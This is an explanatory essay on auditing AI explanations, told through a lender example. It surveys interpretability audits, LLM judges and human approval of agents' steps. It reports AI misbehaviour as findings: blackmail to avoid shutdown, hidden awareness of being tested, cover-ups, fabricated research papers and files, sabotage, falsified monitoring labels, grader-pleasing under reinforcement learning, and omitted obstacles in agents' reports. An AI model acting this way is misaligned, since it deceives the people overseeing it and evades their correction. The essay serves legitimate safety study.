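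Repairs can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. If the lender trains twenty versions of its model and keeps the one whose reasoning raises the fewest alarms, it may pick a version that copies notes without mentioning them. The lender should therefore choose between versions by testing what they do, for instance by changing the note and checking whether the decision changes. Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of correction methods supports this precaution, because the gradient penalty looked perfect only when they judged it by gradients.

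Even developers who never score the reasoning may learn less from it in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

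### What internal activity can add to an audit

A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The simplest way to find a concept in the activations is to average them over many texts that involve the concept and subtract their average over texts that don't. The result is a direction, and developers can measure how far the activations for any new text lie along it.

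A more ambitious method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into thousands or millions of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The labels researchers give these features are less reliable than they look. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. An active feature can therefore suggest which concept the model is using, but someone still has to check.

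In *Auditing hidden objectives*, Anthropic practised tracing a model's behaviour to its cause. One team deliberately trained a model with a hidden defect. The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the automated scorers used in training, by exploiting 52 of their supposed quirks. Four other teams, who didn't know about the defect, investigated the model to find the root cause of its behaviour. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so the exercise can't show how much the internals contributed.

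Audits of real models have produced findings that the models' text alone did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a misalignment rate of 0% in one evaluation. *Balancing rigor and utility* recounts that Lindsey's team found this suspicious, and that the model turned out to be aware of the evaluation. When the team suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Anthropic could no longer take the 0% at face value. Discounting a score is a modest action, but it matters a great deal if the developer uses that score to help decide whether to release the model.

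*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 6.5% of audit turns the model internally treated the scenario as a safety test without showing this in its text. Features for concealment were also active during two episodes in which earlier versions covered up their actions. Such evidence helps investigators tell a cover-up from a clumsy mistake, which may not be clear from the transcript. However, the feature analyses used early versions, and the released model may have behaved differently.

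These findings changed people's decisions, so they are actionable by the standard of Orgad and colleagues, who cite one of Anthropic's audits as an example. So far, the decisions have mostly been about what to believe and what to investigate next, which is a separate step from repairing the model.

### From internal findings to training data

The most direct repair is to remove the training data that cause the problem. Orgad and colleagues describe an older technique, influence functions, which estimates how much each training example helps or harms a model. Researchers used it in 2017 to find mislabelled examples. In 2025, a robotics team used it to discard harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

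In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Lindsey, developed a method for isolating character traits in a model's activations. They studied two small open models and three traits they called evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, they instructed the model to show it in one set of answers and avoid it in another, then subtracted the second set's average activations from the first's.

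Developers can use the direction to flag data before training on them. In a simplified example, activations have two numbers instead of thousands. If sycophantic answers average (1.0, 0.8) and other answers average (0.2, 0.2), the direction is the difference, (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. An answer in the training data with activations (0.7, 0.5) lies 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.86 along it. The model's own answer to the same question, at (0.3, 0.1), lies 0.30 along it. The gap of 0.56 indicates how strongly training on this example would push the model towards sycophancy. A developer can rank a dataset by this gap and inspect or remove the examples with the largest gaps.

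Chen and colleagues found that the further training moved a model along a direction, the more of the trait it tended to show afterwards (the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect). They also ranked real conversations between people and chatbots by the gap, along that direction, between the chatbot's answer and the model's own. Models trained on the conversations with the largest gaps showed more of the trait than models trained on a random selection, even after a language model had filtered out the openly bad examples. The method can therefore find harmful data that look harmless. However, its users have to know which trait to look for and generate the model's own answer to every question in the dataset, which takes a lot of computation at the scale of a leading developer.

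OpenAI studied models that had already gone wrong. Earlier research had found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues reproduced this in GPT-4o with insecure code and with bad advice in fields such as health. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after training. One of the features that had become more active responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model made it misbehave, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced their misbehaviour, so the feature helped cause the problem.

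Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour, but a developer could have tried that without knowing about the feature. The feature is more useful for diagnosis. It explains why training on bad advice about cars can affect answers about politics, and it could become more active before the usual tests found any misbehaviour. A developer could monitor the feature during training and check the training data when its activity rises.

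### Is a prompt just as good?

Developers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs. This is attractive because it requires no retraining. The simplest alternative is to write an instruction in the prompt, but for a long time few researchers compared the two methods.

The benchmark *AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a language model bring a given concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a low score on any of these sharply lowered the combined score. Prompting averaged about 0.9, while steering with features from sparse autoencoders averaged less than 0.2. Fine-tuning, which means further training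 on examples, also did much better than steering with the features. Orgad and colleagues accept the result and cite it as a reason why interpretability researchers should compare their methods with simpler ones.

AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the simple difference between averages did best. Persona vectors are differences of this kind, so the benchmark gives some support for using them to flag data. It gives much less support for using internal features for steering.

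The two camps overlap somewhat. Representation fine-tuning, one of the fine-tuning methods that did well, grew out of interpretability findings. The concepts in AxBench were also mostly topics and styles, which are easy to request in a prompt. A lender that wants its model to write shorter refusal letters, for example, should just ask for them in the prompt. It is harder to write a prompt that stops a model from recognising a test, because telling the model that it isn't being tested could make it suspect that it is, so Lindsey's team had a good reason to intervene on the activations.

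### How far do repairs spread?

A developer can test a model on only a few of the situations it will meet, so a repair has to work beyond the cases that prompted it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied such repairs in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*.

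The researchers considered whether part of the training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, but concluded that the safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of it was ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from internet text and fiction about how AI systems behave. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers reached this diagnosis by changing the training and the scenarios and observing the results, without examining the model's internals.

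They then compared several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word:

| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
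| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in situations almost identical to the test helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. Another set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, was the least similar to the test, but it worked as well as the best of the near-identical examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text. This result depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

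The reasons in these data were part of the answer to the user, and the researchers had switched off the separate reasoning that precedes an answer. They were therefore teaching the model what a good justification contains. Google warns against a different practice, penalising a model for what it reveals while working.

The near-copies were inefficient and, more seriously, lowered the misbehaviour rate on the test but not in Kutasov and colleagues' separate automated audits, which covered other situations. So the model looked safer without being much safer in general. Anthropic used such data for only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. Its 0% score had also made Lindsey's team suspicious.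 A lender would make the same mistake if it trained its model on the files it uses to check for bias.

The advice data did better in the audits, as did a third approach, which used invented documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. In another experiment, a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which matters because a repair made early in training can wear off. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a study in which AI agents tried to repair ten such faults, did not test whether its gains would last through later training.

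Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why training on documents works better than training on chats. After training on the documents, the models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning shortcuts that its training tasks reward, so the developer still has to repair those tasks.

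Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the experiments show that the effects of training on some data spread much further than others, on the measures the researchers had, while Lindsey was describing the results of a company's training as a whole. New faults had also kept appearing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

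Lindsey's team has therefore moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. It now puts more effort into finding the root causes of particular incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. It also puts more effort into monitoring activations directly for problems that don't appear in the model's written reasoning. The team also wants to predict how a given kind of training will change a model. Developers now learn this mostly by training the model and then testing it, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

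## Can automated reviewers, or people approving an agent's plans, supply the feedback?

A lender that decides thousands of applications a week can't have an officer read every explanation it sends out. It could have a language model read them instead, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model's reasoning. If the lender uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, it could also ask a person to approve each step before the agent takes it. Both methods produce plenty of feedback, but it is harder to tell how good that feedback is.

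### How a language model judges an explanation

Developers call a model in this role a judge. It receives the case, the output, the stated reasons and a rubric, which is a list of questions with instructions for scoring the answers. Suppose the lender's original formula refuses the applicant, and the letter blames their debt and their recent move. The rubric asks:

- Does every fact in the letter match the file?
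- Could the applicant understand the letter?
- Did each stated reason lower the score?
- Does the letter leave out a factor that decided the outcome?

The judge can answer the first two questions by reading, and the letter passes both because the applicant did move recently. The other two are about faithfulness, and answering them requires the results of rerunning the formula with changed inputs. Removing the recent move leaves the score at −0.7, while removing the postcode flag raises it to 0.1, so the letter names a factor that had no effect and omits one that did. Without these results, a judge has to infer from the text which factors mattered. Du and colleagues' experiment with maths problems suggests that it would do this imperfectly, since language models could only partly tell from the text which steps had mattered.

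The lender can log the judge's verdict, escalate the case to an officer, or use the verdict in training. Mistakes matter more in training than in a log. Suppose 200 of 10,000 letters are unfaithful, and the judge flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 160 unfaithful letters and 490 faithful ones. An officer can read all 650 and sort them out without having to read the other 9,350. But if the lender trains its letter-writing model to avoid whatever the judge flagged, about three-quarters of the letters it uses as bad examples will be faithful.

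### Do the verdicts match those of experts?

*Into the Unknown* (2026), one of the larger recent tests, had nine AI agents each work on 15 open research problems and write a paper on each. According to Inc. Russia, ten specialists from US national laboratories set the problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times. It failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they described work the agents had not done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the agents' own logs.

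A paper of this kind explains what the agent did, and a judge can check much of that explanation against the code. Scientific quality is harder to judge. The scientists agreed with GPT-6 Astra about the direction of the research in every case, but about its scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

A two-thirds agreement rate could be respectable or worthless. If a judge and a scientist each rejected 80% of papers at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But experts don't always agree with each other either. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* relays a criticism by the research firm SemiAnalysis that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on part of an older test of office work. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a lender should measure how often two of its officers agree before it decides that the judge's agreement rate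 is too low.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) re-examined the 540 verdicts on these papers and found that they were stable when the same judge ran again, so the scoring wasn't random, though the judge could still be consistently biased. Papers from longer runs scored worse on integrity, but the association disappeared after controlling for the agent and the task. A developer who responded to the verdicts by stopping agents sooner would therefore probably not have improved the papers' integrity.

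GPT-6 Astra, the judge, was also one of the nine agents, and it came first. Eleven of its 15 papers passed the integrity checks, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, four for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six agents. It recorded no mismatches between its own papers and code. This may be because its papers were better or because it was lenient towards its own work.

Even the strongest models available as judges have limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

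An earlier round of the project produced the kind of mistake that a judge can miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was accurate, but the explanation was wrong. A judge that made the same mistake in its own work might well accept that explanation.

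An obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different developer, though two models trained on similar text may miss some of the same errors. Researchers still pay people to judge the work when quality is the main thing being measured. In the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, human evaluators compare every piece of work with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

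### Training a model to please its grader

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model can learn to pursue favorable verdicts instead of what the developers want. The two goals are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior as long as the judge rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while its leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could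 finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognise it as a test. They made the grader's wishes conflict with another authority's because, in early trials, models that learned one party's wishes assumed that the others wanted the same.

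They ran a similar test on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For these they compared odds, since a percentage that is already close to 0 or 100 has little room to move:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader supposedly likes it and the other authority doesn't, and p₂ is how often it does so when their preferences are swapped. The formula gives about 0.7 for the early version's broken promises and 4.2 for the late version's. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

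This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader. The evidence comes from unreleased versions of one model, mostly on programming tasks, and safety training might reduce the effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would do so reliably, because there is nothing for the training to penalise when a model correctly guesses what the grader wants.

Reading the model's reasoning reveals only some of this behaviour. In tests aimed at it, the o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. A lender that trains on a judge's verdicts therefore needs a second source of verdicts that it never uses in training. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's don't, the model is probably learning what the first judge scores highly.

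### Approving an agent's steps

The feedback could also come from a person. Suppose the lender uses an agent to prepare loan files, and the agent asks an officer for permission before it corrects a record, orders a credit report or sends a letter. Each request comes with a short rationale, and each time the officer approves or rejects a request, that decision is feedback.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having a person approve an agent's plans wears that person out. Officers who face one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. A tired officer approves a rationale because it reads fluently. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve without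 thinking, so the cycle repeats. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the approvals used for training include ones given without careful review.

An example with invented numbers shows when the loop would take hold. An agent can submit a thorough plan, or a smooth one that hides a flaw. Alert officers approve 90% of the thorough plans and 60% of the smooth ones. Tired officers approve only 70% of the thorough plans, because they send more of them back for being long, but 98% of the smooth ones. If tired officers give 30% of the feedback, thorough plans are approved more often, at 84% against 71%. If they give 70% of it, smooth plans are approved more often, at 87% against 76%. The two rates are equal when tired officers give about 52% of the feedback, and the lender could not tell from the approval records whether their share was above or below that.

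### How much of the loop has anyone measured?

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Link | Evidence they give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers tire | Developers' own accounts, and older research on automation | Errors caught per hour by people who approve agents' steps |
| Tired approvers accept fluent rationales | Experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do | How often a good rationale gets a bad step approved |
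| Approvals count as success | Developers commonly train on human feedback and track users' disapproval | How much weight training gives to approvals of agents' steps |
| Training favours what is easy to approve | People prefer and trust models that flatter them | A comparison of agents trained on alert and tired people's approvals |

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closest to measuring the last link, but its grader was a program. The broader claim that overseeing AI erodes the skills oversight requires also relies partly on studies of other activities. One cited study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite different from approving a plan.

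Mitchell and colleagues give no approval rate for coding agents, which programmers already supervise by approving their plans. Even a reliable rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because a high one could mean either that the agent is good or that people approve its plans without reading them. Similarly, the number of times a loan officer overrides a system doesn't show whether the officer is careful.

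The accounts that approvers read are not always complete, either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If the loan agent can't open an applicant's payslip and doesn't report it, the officer may approve a refusal without knowing that the income figure is a guess. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or replacing sources they couldn't reach with others.

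### What the remedies cost

Mitchell and colleagues assemble a long list of remedies from research on automation and interface design, but they report no trial of them on people who supervise agents. The calculations below therefore show what a lender would take on if an officer reviewed 200 steps a day.

Planted errors are the most informative check. The lender adds known mistakes to the agent's requests and counts how many the officer rejects. If it plants two a day, or 40 in a month, and the officer catches 30, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. A month is therefore long enough to spot an officer who has stopped reading, but too short to rank two good ones. The software must also block any planted step that the officer approves, and the lender can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that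 such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their work to score well on it. For example, an officer who loses a bonus for each missed plant will learn to recognise plants.

If officers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, the recommendation can't anchor their decision. The lender also gets a record of their independent judgment, which it needs if it wants feedback that doesn't just echo the model. At two minutes a step, however, 200 steps would take nearly seven hours. The lender could do this only for serious steps and a random 5% of the others, which would take about 20 minutes a day. Officers may still dislike it, as people often dislike designs that make them think first.

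In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work, such as one loan file, and presents all the changes together. Reviewing ten batches of 20 steps interrupts the officer less than 200 separate requests, and the officer can see whether the steps make sense as a whole. But the agent has already taken the steps by then, so anything irreversible, such as sending the refusal letter, has to wait for separate approval. The feedback is also less specific, because an engineer can't tell which of the 20 steps in a rejected batch was wrong unless the officer marks it.

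*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the oversight before the agent starts. It argues that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. The person in charge should set rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the results and revise the rules. For the loan agent, one rule might be that it never changes an income figure without a payslip. This lets the person focus on the cases that need attention, but it depends on foreseeing what can go wrong, and the inspection relies partly on justifications the agent produced. The argument is philosophical, and the paper reports no measurements.

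Automated verdicts need checking too, and the usual mistake would be to audit only the letters the judge flagged. In the earlier example, the 9,350 letters that passed include 40 unfaithful ones. A random sample of 300 would contain one or two of these on average, with a 28% chance of containing none. Even if auditors found none, about 1% of the passed letters, or some 93, could plausibly be unfaithful, in which case the judge would have missed more than a third of all the unfaithful letters. At five minutes a letter, checking the sample takes 25 hours. This is still worth doing before the verdicts are used for training, and the auditors should read the letters without seeing the judge's verdicts.

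### Would better tools be enough?

Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose for approval fatigue are tools, but they argue that clearer explanations and fuller logs won't solve it on their own, because reading explanations takes the same attention that long sessions exhaust, and explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment. Better interfaces also don't shorten a shift or remove a productivity target that rewards quick approval.

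The reply is right about explanations that people have to read and weigh, but less convincing about tools that do the checking themselves. A program can compare the agent's summary with the log of what it did, and it is as reliable on the two-hundredth step as on the first. If the loan agent had not opened the payslip, such a check could have alerted the officer, whatever was in the summary. In the maze experiments, too, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made errors quick to see.

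These tools work where there is a record to check against. They can establish that the agent ordered a credit report, that the letter matches the file, or that the postcode flag decided the outcome. No record shows whether the lender should refuse someone because of their postcode. If automatic checks handle the factual questions, officers will have fewer requests to approve and more time for questions about what the lender should do, provided that the lender doesn't give each officer more agents to supervise.
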